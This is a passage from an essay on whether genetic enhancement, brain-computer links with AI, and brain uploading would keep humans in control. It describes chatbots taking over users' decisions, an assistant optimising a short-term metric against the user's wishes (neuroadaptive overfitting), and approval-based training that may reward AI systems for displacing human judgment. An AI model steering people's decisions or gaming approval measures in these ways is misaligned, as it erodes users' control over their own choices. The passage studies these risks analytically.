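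Agar bases his case against the radical kind on species-relativism, his view that what our species rightly values may have no value for another. A climber whose enhanced body could carry her up Everest in a few hours would reach the same summit as other climbers, but without the difficulty, the risk and the dependence on companions, which are much of what makes people want to climb. Agar thinks radical enhancement of the mind could remove much of what we value from many of our activities and relationships at once. It might also weaken a person's connection to her own past, if the things she used to care about came to seem trivial.

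Bostrom replied that we already value intelligence, health and control over our emotions, so our present values give us reason to want much more of them. But he also compares us to chimpanzees, who could hardly imagine what human abilities are like. Rueda argues that this comparison undermines the reply. If we can't imagine posthuman abilities, we can't know whether posthumans would still care about the things we wanted those abilities for.

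Agar's argument is a stronger reason to refuse radical enhancement than to deny that radically enhanced people are human. Some ordinary people find no value in mountains, novels or friendship, and nobody doubts that they are human. The argument matters more for control, because a ruler who cannot see why other people care about such things is likely to govern them badly. That would be a reason to keep such rulers out of office whether or not they are human.

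### Can small steps ever add up?

There is a simple argument that enhancement never takes anyone outside humanity. A child who is six IQ points smarter than her parents is plainly still human. So is her own child, who gains another six points. If no single gain of this size makes someone stop being human, no number of them does, and our descendants will be human however intelligent they become.

This argument has the same form as the ancient paradox of the heap. Taking one grain from a heap of sand leaves a heap, so it seems someone could keep taking grains until only one was left and still have a heap. Philosophers disagree about where the reasoning fails. Some think there is an exact number of grains at which the heap ends, though nobody can know it, while others think "heap" fits the pile less and less well as it shrinks. But they agree that one grain is not a heap, so a vague boundary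 can still have clear cases on either side.

Evolution is a real example of small steps adding up to a change of kind. Each of our ancestors resembled its parents closely enough to belong to the same species, yet our distant ancestors were fish.

So the argument fails in its general form. Its conclusion could still be true, because the paradox of the heap depends on the number of grains mattering to whether something is a heap. Intelligence may not matter to whether someone is human, just as adding grains to a pile of sand never stops it from being sand. Agar's biological test and Ord's test of moral agency set no upper limit on intelligence. A person who became a thousand times more intelligent overnight would pass both if she met their other conditions, so whether the change is gradual makes no difference. A test that does limit ability would have to exclude sufficiently enhanced beings,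 even if nobody could say which generation was the last to qualify.

Gradual change does make control easier in practice, because each generation can see how the last change turned out and stop if it went wrong. A sudden leap would not allow this. But with genetic enhancement, the people who decide whether to continue are choosing for someone else.

### When someone else does the designing

In *The Future of Human Nature* (2003), the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas objected to parents choosing a child's genes to suit their own plans. He argued that to live freely, people must be able to regard themselves as the sole authors of their lives. Parents who choose a child's genes in this way become co-authors without the child's consent. The child can't answer back, withdraw from the arrangement or ever do the same to the parents. Habermas feared that people designed this way could not fully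 regard themselves as their designers' equals.

The usual reply is that nobody chooses their own genes or upbringing. Parents send children to violin lessons and bring them up in a religion, and chance determines the rest. Habermas answered that teenagers can argue with and reject their upbringing but not their genome. This overstates the difference, because people can't undo their first language or the effects of early malnutrition either. A more intelligent child may also be better able to criticise her parents' plans for her.

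The reply works well for intelligence, which is useful in almost any life. It works much less well for traits such as obedience or devotion to a cause, because a designer who chose these would be choosing what the child would want. Chance also gives people temperaments they did not ask for, but a designer could benefit from the child's obedience.

Embryo selection doesn't alter anyone, because if the parents had picked another embryo, a different person would have been born. But some of Habermas's worry about parents imposing a plan on their child still applies, because the parents will know the embryo's genetic score. ASRM warns that they might encourage or restrict the child's opportunities based on that score, against the child's own wishes. They would then be imposing their plan more through upbringing than through genes.

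The effect on human control depends on who the designers are. If they are parents, no single plan is likely to shape a whole generation, because parents are numerous and want different things. Competition might make their choices more alike. Fechtel (2026), in *Is Your Embryo Harvard Material?*, accuses screening companies of pressing parents to help their children compete from the first moments of life.

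Companies have a less visible influence. They decide which traits to report and how to calculate the scores, and few parents can check their work. Live Science (2026) published a warning that no agreed standard says how accurate the science must be before companies use it on embryos, that little compels them to disclose which studies they rely on, and that misleading advertising rarely has consequences. If one company's scores guided millions of families, its staff would influence the next generation without any public authority to do so.

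A state could go further and try to breed loyal citizens, but today's methods would not be effective, and a government would get more obedience from schools and police. Gusev cites a study in which common genetic variants accounted for only about 6% of the variation in children's behaviour, on average. Even if a genetic score captured all of that 6%, using it to choose the best of ten embryos would shift a trait by only about a quarter of a standard deviation.

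With radical methods, a government might one day produce successors who reliably wanted what it wanted. They could pass every membership test and make every large decision themselves, so humans would be in control. But their wishes would come from the people who designed them, and a small group could keep directing the world after its members had died. The membership tests would not detect this, because they are all about what kind of being rules and not where its aims came from.

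### Would replacing the species be a bad kind of extinction?

If enhancement went on long enough, *Homo sapiens* might disappear without anyone dying early. Rueda notes that this differs from extinction by asteroid or nuclear war because people might bring it about on purpose, and asks whether they would even have a duty to do so.

The argument that humanity has a duty to create posthuman successors starts from the philosopher Julian Savulescu's principle that parents who are going to have a child should have the one with the best prospects of a good life. Nearly everyone wants humanity to have descendants, so the same reasoning suggests that humanity should have the best descendants it can. If posthuman lives would contain much more well-being than human ones, an impartial judge would prefer them, regardless of species. A strict utilitarian, who wants the greatest total well-being, might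 then see the end of our species as a sacrifice we owe our successors.

Rueda rejects this duty for three reasons:

- Many people would refuse to take part, so humans and posthumans would probably live side by side, perhaps with new hierarchies or violence between them.
- People and animals alive during the change would bear its costs for the sake of beings who might never exist. (An asteroid could strike when the project was half finished.)
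- We don't know what posthumans would value, so we might work for centuries towards a paradise they did not want.

A defender could answer that posthuman lives might be good enough and last long enough to outweigh the harms. Rueda considers this too uncertain to justify imposing those harms on people now.

Rueda's first two objections are about how the change would happen, and they would be much weaker if it were slow, cheap and open to everyone. The third would remain, but it also applies, to a lesser degree, to ordinary descendants, since we don't know what people will value in five hundred years. So Rueda gives good reasons against a programme to replace humanity, but he does not show that it would be a disaster if our species ended as the unplanned result of free choices by many generations of parents. He concedes that this could happen even through moderate enhancement. D'Agostino (2026),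 in *Optimized Offspring*, likewise describes the effects of embryo editing on the species as unclear.

Under a strict species test, that slow change would count as a complete loss of human control, since no humans would be left. But nobody would have taken power from humans. Each generation would have passed it to its children, as every generation does, and those children would have differed from their parents slightly more than children do now.

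### Making humans smarter to keep up with AI

Some people hope that enhancement could keep humans in charge of AI. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares (2025) call for a worldwide halt to developing superhuman AI and suggest that people with enhanced intelligence might later work out how to build it safely. The idea is attractive because nearly everyone would accept the people in control as human.

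Even small gains could matter if enough people had them, because a modest rise in the average greatly increases the number of people at the top. If every child gained six IQ points, the share scoring above 145 would rise from about 1 in 740 to about 1 in 215. There would be more than three times as many people of the kind who make difficult scientific discoveries. But every family would have to use IVF. If one birth in a hundred involved embryo selection, the number of such people would grow by only about 2.5%.

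The larger problem is that embryo selection is too slow to keep people level with AI. A child from an embryo that parents select in December 2026 will turn 25 in 2052. AI systems already do much technical work as well as skilled professionals, and they improve markedly each year. Editing many genes at once would give larger gains, but researchers would first have to make it work, and the children would still need to grow up. Stimulants avoid the wait, but their effects are far too small.

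Enhancement could therefore help only if AI development stopped or slowed greatly for decades, as it would under the halt that Yudkowsky and Soares want. Governments would have to maintain that halt for about 25 years before the first selected children were old enough to contribute much, and almost everyone enforcing it would be unenhanced.

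## When a person is linked to an AI, which of them decides?

Enhanced children would need decades to grow up, but an adult can start working through an AI system today. Some people who build or write about AI hope that merging with it will keep humanity in charge. A linked person is human under all five membership tests, so the tests allow us to call the result human control. But it is unclear who makes the decisions, because the person might direct the AI system or might only pass on what it produces.

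### The case for merging

In 2017 Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, argued in *The Merge* that superhuman AI, genetic enhancement and brain-machine interfaces would all arrive unless humanity destroyed itself first. He reasoned that two species that both want to dominate the planet will come into conflict, so everyone should be on one team. He called a merge "probably our best-case scenario". The alternative was for humans to serve as a "biological bootloader for digital intelligence" (a bootloader is a small program that starts a larger one) and then fade away. Eight years later, in *The Gentle Singularity*, he wrote that "the merge happens slowly", that high-bandwidth brain-computer interfaces might exist by 2035, and that at least some people would probably choose to "plug in".

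Similarly, Elon Musk says the long-term purpose of Neuralink, his brain implant company, is a connection fast enough that people can be "symbiotic with AI", because he thinks fingers are too slow. The neuroscientists Zheng and Meister (2024) quote this remark to dispute it in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*.

Vitalik Buterin, who created the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, proposed a longer route in his essay *My techno-optimism* (2023). He wants people to work more closely with AI systems instead of handing everything over to them. BCIs would be the first step, because they could shorten each exchange between person and computer from seconds to milliseconds and require much less effort. Biological improvements to the brain could follow, and eventually uploading, though Buterin admits that the later stages get weird.

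In *Humanity's Next Leap*, published in Hyperdimensional, the policy writer Dean Ball focuses on devices that need no surgery, such as earphones that might one day read brain activity. He compares AI to writing, which changed how people think, and imagines each person as the chief executive of a vast organisation of AI workers. Ball does not know whether such devices would let people keep pace with AI, but he thinks humans may well lose their primacy if they don't try.

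These writers differ in detail, but they share an argument with three steps:

1. AI systems will far outpace unaided people.
2. People who are joined to AI systems will share the systems' power.
3. So people will stay in control.

The third step is the disputed one. A linked person might benefit from everything an AI system can do without directing any of it, just as train passengers travel as fast as the driver but have no say in where the train goes. Ball's chief executive could set the strategy and overrule the staff, or could sign whatever they submit.

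Altman's own examples make the third step look doubtful. In 2017 he thought the merge had already begun, because "Our phones control us and tell us what to do when", and he said he found it very hard to resist what algorithms steered him towards. If that is an early stage of merging, merging can reduce a person's control. Altman would presumably answer that he was hoping for a successful merge and that nobody had yet worked out what one looks like. But then the argument has to explain what makes a merge successful besides a faster connection.

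### What the devices can do

Brain-computer interfaces (BCIs) are still mainly medical experiments. Neuralink implanted its device in its first trial participant, Noland Arbaugh, in January 2024, and said two years later that it had enrolled 21 people worldwide. Most participants have severe paralysis and use the implant to operate a computer. According to UCLA Samueli's *AI Co-Pilot Boosts Noninvasive Brain-Computer Interface by Interpreting User Intent* (2025), the risks and costs of neurosurgery still outweigh the benefits, so implants of this kind remain in small pilot trials more than twenty years after researchers first demonstrated them.

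Devices that stay outside the skull are safer but much less precise. In *Comparison of Point-and-Click Performance Between the Brainfingers BCI and the Mouse* (2026), people conveyed about 5 to 6 bits of information a second with a mouse and less than half a bit a second with the BCI on the same task. For now, the mouse is still the faster link to a computer for anyone with working hands.

Speech decoding has improved quickly. Zheng and Meister cite an implant that in 2023 turned attempted speech into text at up to 62 words a minute, about half the speed of an expert typist. In 2025 Erin Kunz and colleagues at Stanford University showed that implants could also pick up some words that people only imagined saying. They also tested a safeguard that kept the decoder off until the user imagined a particular phrase.

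The safeguard matters because people have many words in mind that they don't intend to say. Jiang (2026), in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, points out that a decoder may detect a word someone is silently reading, deliberately holding back, or considering along with several others. The word becomes something the person has said only when they select and confirm it. Better electrodes will reveal more of these candidate words, but the person will still need time to choose among them.

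Investors are funding brain interfaces well before the technology has delivered results. Altman's own interface company, Merge Labs, was worth $850 million before it had fully launched, according to The Debrief's *Altman's Merge Labs Joins the High-Stakes Race to Merge Human Minds*. It raised $252 million in January 2026, with OpenAI among the investors. Merge Labs hopes to connect with neurons through molecules and ultrasound, without putting electrodes into brain tissue, but its research is at an early stage and it has no product.

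In 2026, nearly everyone who thinks partly through AI does so by typing or talking to a chatbot. Altman allowed for this in 2017, when he suggested that the merge might mean everyone becoming close friends with a chatbot. Implants are still useful for studying who decides, because engineers who combine a person's signals with an AI system's have to specify exactly how much each one counts.

### Sharing control of a robot arm

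In a typical system, a program called a decoder turns brain signals into a guess about the movement the user intends. An AI helper compares this guess with what its camera detects, such as cups on a table, and calculates a movement that would reach the most likely goal. Another program combines the two movements, and the arm carries out the result. The user watches and tries to correct any error, which produces new brain signals for the decoder.

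A common way to combine the two is a weighted average:

action = a × human signal + (1 − a) × AI signal

Here a is the person's share, between 0 and 1. Muelling and colleagues used this formula for a robot arm in *Autonomy Infused Teleoperation with Application to BCI Manipulation* (2015).

Suppose the decoded human signal would move the arm right at 10 centimetres a second, and the AI signal would move it left at the same speed. Counting rightward speeds as positive, if a is 0.8, the arm's speed is 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × (−10) = 6, so it moves right at 6 centimetres a second. If a is 0.2, the speed is 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × (−10) = −6, so the arm moves left, against the person's wishes. If both signals would move the arm right at 10 centimetres a second, it moves at that speed whatever the value of a. Watching a person and an AI system work smoothly together is therefore a poor way to find out which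 would prevail if they disagreed.

Someone or something also has to set the user's share of control. Muelling and colleagues left this to a program, which reduced the user's share as it grew more confident that it had identified the user's goal. They added a safety rule that raised the user's share again when the user's commands differed greatly from the program's plan, so that the user could break away from the plan. Without that rule, the user would have had little power to correct a program that was confident but wrong about the goal.

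A low value of *a* doesn't always mean that the person has little control, as an experiment at the University of California, Los Angeles shows. *Brain–computer interface control with artificial intelligence copilots* (Lee and colleagues, 2025) describes tests of an AI helper with four people, one of whom was paralysed from the waist down. The participants wore caps that recorded electrical activity from the scalp. In one task they steered a cursor to eight targets on a screen and had to hold it on each for half a second. In the other they used a robot arm to move blocks across a table to marked positions.

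With the AI copilot, the paralysed participant's performance with the cursor was almost four times better, according to Scimex's *AI could help brain-computer interfaces assist people with paralysis*. The robot arm results were more striking. In trials with a single block, this participant succeeded in none of 32 attempts without the copilot and in 10 of 32 with it. The other three people went from 25 successes in 80 attempts to 63 in 80. The paralysed participant also moved all four blocks in about six and a half minutes, which had been impossible without help. (These results come from people whose signals the decoder could read. Lee and colleagues tried two more people with paraplegia for a day, but could not decode their attempted leg movements well enough to continue.)

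The copilot took over part of the work. Once the arm came within 2.54 centimetres of a block, it picked the block up automatically. But the participant still gained control in the ordinary sense, because they could now move blocks they had wanted to move but couldn't. If a had been 1, the arm would have followed every error of the decoder, which would not have helped the participant.

The participant chose the goal, and the AI system supplied the skill. This works as long as the system recognises the person's goal. The copilot's camera software searched for small cubes and crosses. Someone who wanted to knock the blocks off the table, or wave to a friend, would have received no help, and the arm might have picked up a nearby block instead. If AI systems come to help with larger matters in this way, whoever decides which goals they recognise will have a good deal of power over the people who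 use them.

Performance can also rise while control falls. Nagarajan (2026), in *Slow-Fast Brain-Computer Interfaces*, describes one version of this, called neuroadaptive overfitting, in which an AI helper keeps adjusting itself to improve some short-term measure and makes things worse by a standard the user cares about more. For example, a woman might write letters through a brain-computer interface that suggests how to finish her sentences and treats each suggestion she accepts as a success. When she is tired, she accepts sentences that are nearly what she meant, and the system learns to offer more like them. Her letters become smoother and faster to write but less her own, and a test of words per minute would measure only the gain in speed.

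Nagarajan proposes varying how much the system helps. It should act quickly when the user's intention is clear and little is at stake, and ask for confirmation or return control when the intention is uncertain or a mistake would be serious. Decisions about treaties and wars would clearly call for the slower approach, but competition with faster rivals might make people unwilling to accept the delay.

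### Ten bits a second

In arguing for Neuralink, Musk assumes that people think much faster than they can type or talk. Zheng and Meister think this is an illusion. They estimate that human behaviour carries only about 10 bits of information a second, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question with both answers equally likely.

They count only differences that matter to the task. For a typist, it matters which key she presses but not how hard. An expert types 120 words a minute, or about 10 characters a second. Written English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit, so the typist produces about 10 bits a second. At that rate, an eight-hour day yields 288,000 bits, or 36 kilobytes, which is a small fraction of the size of an ordinary phone photograph.

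Ten bits a second is an approximate figure. In Zheng and Meister's survey, memorising random digits runs at about 5 bits a second, and speech and reading at roughly 30 to 45. But even at 40 bits a second, an eight-hour working day would total only 144 kilobytes, while our eyes take in more than a billion bits every second.

To check whether slow fingers explain the low figure, Zheng and Meister looked for tasks in which movement hardly matters, such as solving a Rubik's cube blindfolded. The competitor first studies the cube, then puts on the blindfold and turns it from memory. One record holder spent about 5.5 seconds studying a cube that could have been in any of about 2^65 arrangements, which is 65 bits of information, or 11.8 bits a second. If the hands were the bottleneck, studying the cube should take much less time than turning it, but competitors typically spend about as long on each.

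If human thought limits how fast a person can communicate with a computer, a faster connection will not remove that limit. Zheng and Meister predict that Musk's brain would communicate through an implant at about 10 bits a second, and suggest that he could use a telephone instead.

The neuroscientist Britton Sauerbrei told the *New York Times* (Zimmer, 2024) that the estimate leaves out the unconscious signals people use to stand, walk or recover from a trip, and that including these would give a vastly higher figure. But he called the argument "pretty airtight" for conscious tasks, which include deciding whether to sign a treaty.

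Matt Angle makes a different objection in *The Speed of Human Thought, and Its Implications for Brain-Computer Interfaces*, published on the website of Paradromics, a company that is developing high-data-rate implants and so has an interest in the answer. Angle imagines a fairground game in which a player shoots a basketball at the left hoop on seeing a cat and the right hoop on seeing a dog. The choice conveys one bit of information. A paralysed player could make it by saying "left" to a robot, but would miss the fun of throwing. Angle also notes that reading a slow signal may still require a detailed recording, just as a speed camera needs a sharp picture to capture the few characters on a number plate. These are good reasons to build better implants for patients, but they don't suggest that anyone would make decisions faster.

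Jiang's reservation bears more directly on Musk's hope. All the measurements come from people using ordinary bodies and ordinary tools, so they can't rule out a faster inner stream of plans that never shows in behavior, though nobody has found one. Jiang gives reasons to doubt that such a stream would be thousands of times faster, since the human brain evolved to run a body whose muscles work at a certain speed.

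If Zheng and Meister are roughly right, the second step of the case for merging needs qualifying. The linked pair will become more powerful as AI systems improve, but the person's contribution will stay about the same.

A person who contributes very little information can still make the decisive choice. Whether to go to war is a yes-or-no question, so the answer carries at most one bit, and a person could give it while AI systems handled the millions of smaller choices that followed. Slowness is a bigger problem when the person has to take in information. At 45 bits a second, an official with an hour to read can absorb about 20 kilobytes. If an AI system has written a million pages of analysis on the crisis, in practice it will also select the few that the official reads. The official still decides, but on a question that someone or something else has framed. Human advisers have always had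 this power over busy rulers, but rulers could consult rival advisers who thought at the same speed as they did, and could sometimes do the reading themselves.

### Could the AI system be part of the person?

The third step can be defended with a philosophical argument from *The Extended Mind* (1998), in which Andy Clark and David Chalmers argued that a tool can be part of its user's mind. Their example is Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and writes everything he needs to remember in a notebook. When he wants to visit the Museum of Modern Art in New York, he looks up the address, while Inga, who has a normal memory, recalls it. Clark and Chalmers say that the notebook does for Otto what memory does for Inga, so he believed the museum was on 53rd Street even before he opened the notebook, just as she believed it before she thought about it.

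Clark and Chalmers do not count every tool as part of the mind. Otto's notebook qualifies because he always has it with him, can consult it easily and trusts it automatically. They also considered requiring that he had consciously accepted the information in the past, but were unsure about this condition.

A linked person's AI system could easily be as available and as trusted as Otto's notebook. If that makes it part of the person's mind, the person and the AI system are not competing for control, and asking which of them decided would be like asking whether a decision came from Inga or from her memory.

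An AI system differs from Otto's notebook in two ways. First, the notebook contains only what Otto wrote in it, while an AI system produces conclusions that its user has never considered. Under the extra condition that Clark and Chalmers were unsure about, those conclusions would not be the user's own beliefs. Second, when Otto automatically trusts his notebook about an address, the wish to see the museum is still his own, but a minister who automatically trusts an AI system about which treaty to sign also lets the system determine the goal.

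Even if the AI system is part of the person in Clark and Chalmers's sense, human control depends on what difference the human part makes. This suggests asking whether the decision would have been different if the person had judged differently and the AI system had stayed the same.

Suppose the AI signals the robot arm to go left. When a is 0.8, the arm goes left or right as the person wants, so the person passes the test. When a is 0.2, the arm goes left whatever the person wants, only faster if the person agrees, so the person does not decide its direction. The participants in Los Angeles could pass even with a great deal of help, because "the same AI system" means the same program, not the same output. If they had steered towards another block, the same copilot would have helped them pick up that one.

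Of the two doctors described earlier, the one who uses an AI system to check a diagnosis passes, since she would have acted on her own view if the system's had not convinced her. The doctor who signs whatever it produces fails. A person who examines each recommendation and would have rejected a bad one also passes, even if every recommendation is good and she never overrules the system.

Suppose instead that an official considers a proposal carefully and approves it, but the AI system would have gone ahead secretly if she had refused. She made up her own mind, and we might well praise or blame her for it. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt used cases like this to argue that people can be responsible for what they do even when they could not have done otherwise. The official still fails the test, and this seems right for questions of power, because the outcome never depended on her.

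An organisation could apply the test by recording what people think before they see the AI system's recommendation. If they disagree with it in 20 cases out of 100, the organisation can look at what was finally decided in those 20. If the final decision nearly always follows the AI system, the people may have learned something from it and changed their minds for good reasons, or they may have given way. To tell which, the organisation would need to check whether they can explain the change and whether they also give way when the recommendation is wrong.

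Nagarajan proposes the reverse experiment for BCIs, keeping the brain signals the same and changing the AI helper. A letter might change a great deal both when the woman's intentions change and when the company replaces the program that finishes her sentences. She would then share control of her letters with the program, but either experiment alone would show only one of the two influences.

A defender of the extended mind could object that the counterfactual test is unfair because it separates the human part of a linked person from the AI. We don't ask whether the left half of a brain could overrule the right half before agreeing that a person has decided something. One answer is that both halves of Inga's brain belong only to her, whereas the same AI system might be part of a million linked people. If the human parts made no difference, all million votes would reflect a single judgment.

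### Whether people notice

People might object in time if they could always feel when a decision had stopped being theirs. The evidence so far is mixed, and whether they can feel it depends on what they are doing.

People do notice when a program helps them control a robot arm. Collier, Narayan and Admoni (2025), in *The Sense of Agency in Assistive Robotics Using Shared Autonomy*, had 24 people steer an arm with a joystick while a program provided different amounts of help. More help improved performance but weakened participants' sense that they were in control. Earlier work they describe shows that people sometimes give up performance to keep that sense of control. When people with spinal cord injuries spent three weeks comparing manual control with full automation, they were more satisfied with manual control on average, although it took more effort.

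The comparator model, a leading theory of this feeling, may explain why a robot arm is an easy case. On this theory, people compare what happens with what they expected, and feel less in control when the two don't match. Someone who pushes a joystick to the right expects the arm to go right. But a person who asks a chatbot what to do about a failing marriage may have no answer in mind to compare the reply with.

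Implants that give advice are somewhere in between. Frederic Gilbert and colleagues (2019) interviewed six people with epilepsy who had tried a brain implant that warned them when a seizure was likely. The device only gave warnings, and the patient decided what to do. Some felt more confident and more in control of their lives, and one woman came to regard the device as part of herself. But Gilbert's team also recorded severe distress, with feelings of having lost control and of no longer being the same person. Six people are too few to show how common either reaction is, but their accounts show that the same kind of advisory device can feel like part of one person and foreign to another. The feeling is therefore an unreliable guide to who is deciding.

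The chatbot study by Sharma and colleagues is much larger, with a sample of 1.5 million conversations. They mostly measured the risk of disempowerment, but they also looked for signs that it had happened. In some conversations, users had asked an AI assistant to write their personal messages, often word for word and with instructions about when to send them. Some who sent the messages later regretted it and wrote things like "it wasn't me". Sharma and colleagues found signs that people had acted against their own values in 0.018% of conversations (about 270), and signs that they had adopted false beliefs in 0.048% (about 720).

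These figures are probably too low, as Sharma and colleagues say, because people who never realise that a message wasn't really theirs have nothing to regret, and those who do realise may not tell the chatbot. The researchers found no signs of people adopting value judgments that were not their own. That could mean it didn't happen, or that people who have adopted someone else's values see nothing wrong with them.

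Users also gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with a moderate or severe risk of disempowerment. The robot arm studies might lead us to expect the opposite. Perhaps people resent help with something they are already trying to do, but welcome it when they want to avoid a decision. Deferring can be reasonable, as when a patient leaves the choice of treatment to a good doctor, and Sharma and colleagues do not count deference in itself as disempowerment. But if developers train AI systems on users' approval, they may reward the systems for taking over decisions.

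The counterfactual test is therefore incomplete, because it shows only whether a person's judgment makes a difference. A separate inquiry has to establish how the person came by that judgment. A man who has talked to a chatbot every day for a year may pass the test because whatever he decides is done, but if the chatbot gave him the judgments he acts on, passing is much weaker evidence that he is in control.

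### When someone else owns the device

A linked person also depends on whoever owns and maintains the other part of the link. NeuroVista, the company behind the epilepsy implant, ran out of money, and the participants had to have their devices removed. One of them, Rita Leggett, felt that she and the device had become one. She and her husband tried to buy it, but could not. Gilbert and two colleagues described her case in 2023 and asked whether removing such a device against a patient's wishes might violate her human rights.

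People with retinal implants had the opposite problem. The implants send signals from a camera to the nerves of the eye and give blind people a crude form of vision. Eliza Strickland and Mark Harris reported in *IEEE Spectrum* in 2022 that one manufacturer, Second Sight, had stopped supporting its implants, which more than 350 people had received. When a part failed and nobody could repair it, some users lost the vision they had gained. Zheng and Meister write that the major companies in this field have gone out of business, leaving abandoned hardware in patients' eyes.

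These patients lost a sense or a warning signal. Someone who relied on an AI system to reason, remember and plan could lose much more if the system's owner went bankrupt, raised the price or withdrew the service. The threat of withdrawal alone might influence how that person behaved. A judge who depended on a company's goodwill to follow a complicated case would find it hard to rule against that company.

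An owner could also change the AI system without taking it away. If Clark and Chalmers are right, an update to a linked person's AI system could alter part of that person's mind, possibly without their knowledge. Otherwise, it would alter an adviser the person relies on for almost everything. The counterfactual test would not detect this influence, because it concerns what would have happened with the AI system unchanged. A thousand linked officials could each pass the test on Monday, receive the same update overnight, and pass again on Tuesday, even though they all now lean towards a policy that none of them favoured on Monday.

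## Does an upload carry on a human being's control?

A linked person makes decisions with an AI system, and it can be hard to tell how much the person contributes. An upload may be simpler in that respect, because all its judgments come from a model of one human brain. But uploading may have killed the person whose brain was modeled, the upload may have no experiences, and somebody else may own the computer it runs on.

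### What emulation requires

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual plan for emulating a brain. Researchers record the activity of neurons while an animal perceives and moves, and switch some neurons on or off to see what changes. They then preserve the brain with chemicals, cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick and image each slice with an electron microscope. This process destroys the brain. Software traces the neurons from one slice to the next, and people correct its mistakes. The result is a connectome, a map of which neurons connect to which. Modellers turn the map into equations and adjust them until the model's activity matches the recordings. Finally, they give the model a robotic or simulated body so that it can sense and act.

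Zanichelli and colleagues use the word "emulation" only for a model that behaves like the brain for the same internal reasons. They call a model that only reproduces the behaviour a simulation, and give the example of a language model trained on someone's diary. It might imitate the writer's style and opinions very well, but if asked about a childhood event that the diary never mentions, it would probably make something up. An emulation would either remember the event or say that it didn't.

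### How far it has come

Complete connectomes exist only for very small animals. The table gives the position mostly as Zanichelli and colleagues found it in September 2025.

| Animal | Wiring map | Most activity recorded at once | Models so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roundworm (302 neurons) | About ten complete maps | About half the neurons | Basic behaviours in a simulated body |
| Fruit fly | Complete for a female brain and for a male brain and nerve cord | Tens of thousands of neurons | Whole-brain models that predict circuits for feeding and grooming |
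| Zebrafish larva | Whole brain scanned, tracing unfinished | About 80% of the brain | Control of gaze, and swimming in response to moving scenery |
| Mouse | 1 cubic millimetre of cortex, about 0.2% of the brain | About a million neurons, or 1% | Pieces of cortex, with partly inferred wiring |
| Human | 1 cubic millimetre of cortex, about 0.00007% of the brain | Very small areas, in patients | Networks of nearly human size, with simplified neurons |

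The fruit fly has had the most publicity in 2026. In March the company Eon Systems connected a model of 139,255 fly neurons to a simulated body, which walked and groomed itself, according to Nexithon Technologies' *The Fly in the Machine* (2026). The model had no rules for changing its connections, so it could not form memories. In September Google and its partners presented a map of the male fly's brain with more than 166,000 neurons (Januszewski and Jain, *5 amazing visuals show how the male fruit fly’s brain map*, 2026). Programmers soon used models based on it to play *Doom* and *Super Mario 64*, as reported in Tom's Hardware's *Google maps entire brain and central nervous system*.

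Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, examined these demonstrations and concluded that nobody has uploaded a fly. In some, other trained software produced so much of the behavior that the fly's wiring hardly mattered. The model that seemed to play the rhythm game *Beat Saber* had learned only one track, could not play others and made little use of its visual input.

He also explains that a connectome gives the number of connections between two neurons, but not the strength of each connection, the time a signal takes to cross it or the electrical properties of the neurons. Modellers have to estimate these, and one well-known fly model gave every neuron the same values. That was enough for some simple behaviours because flies' brains are very alike and much of what flies do depends on their wiring. In mammals, far more depends on learning. A fly model can therefore succeed without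 capturing anything about the individual fly, but an upload would have to capture the individual person to carry on that person's control.

Even for the worm, the map has not been enough. Scientists published its first version in 1986, and they still cannot reproduce the worm's brain activity in a computer, as the doctoral student Davy Deng points out in the McGovern Institute's *Can (and should) consciousness be uploaded to a machine?*

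Most of the mouse brain is still unmapped, and the McGovern Institute reports that researchers expect to need another 10 to 15 years to finish the map. The images would fill about an exabyte (a billion gigabytes), and images of a human brain would fill at least 2,000 times as much. The cost of mapping has fallen from about $16,500 a neuron for the first worm to roughly $100 for zebrafish larvae. At $100 a neuron, mapping the 86 billion neurons in a human brain would cost $8.6 trillion, and mammals' neurons are bigger and harder to trace.

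Recording neurons' activity may remain an obstacle for longer than mapping them. Nobody has recorded 90% of an animal's neurons at once, even in a worm, and Zanichelli and colleagues expect physical limits to prevent this in mammals for the foreseeable future. Without such recordings, modellers would have to work out what each neuron does from its structure, and they don't yet know how. They also don't know whether a faithful model must include hormones, individual proteins or the glial cells that surround neurons. Computing power is less of a problem. A simple mouse model would need one or two terabytes of memory, which four to seven of the largest AI chips of 2025 could together provide, although moving data between the chips quickly enough is difficult.

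Forecasts of when a human brain will first be emulated vary by decades. Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie (2025), in *What are memories made of?*, surveyed 312 neuroscientists in 2024, only about 7% to 12% of those invited. The median participant expected an emulated worm around 2045, a mouse around 2065 and a human around 2125, and gave about a 40% chance that the structure of a preserved brain holds enough information for a successful emulation. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) cites a 50% chance of human emulation by 2064. AI could bring any of these dates forward. It has already made tracing much cheaper, and Bradley and Saad (2025), in *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment*, think it could automate more of the research.

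### Would the original person survive?

*Mind Uploading* (Chalmers, 2014) describes three main kinds of uploading. Destructive uploading scans the brain and destroys it, as today's brain-mapping methods would. Gradual uploading replaces the brain piece by piece with devices that do the same jobs as the parts they replace. Nondestructive uploading leaves the brain intact, so the original person and the upload both exist afterwards.

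Chalmers gives an argument for pessimism about whether a person survives uploading. Suppose a nondestructive scan of Dave produces an upload called DigiDave. Dave is still alive after the scan, so DigiDave must be someone else. If the scan had killed Dave, DigiDave would be exactly the same, and it is hard to see how killing Dave could turn DigiDave into him. Dave therefore seems not to survive destructive uploading.

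He also gives an argument for optimism. Suppose devices replace 1% of Dave's brain each month. Having that much replaced by a perfect substitute surely doesn't end Dave's life, so he survives the first month and, by the same reasoning, every later one. After 100 months his brain is entirely artificial and he is still Dave. If he can survive a replacement that takes eight years, it is hard to say why he would die if it took an hour, or a second. But replacing the whole brain in a second is much like destructive uploading, which is fatal according to the pessimistic argument.

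Chalmers is fairly confident that people would survive gradual uploading, but much less sure that they would survive destructive uploading. The argument for surviving gradual uploading has the same weakness as the argument about small enhancements, because steps that each seem harmless can add up to a change in kind.

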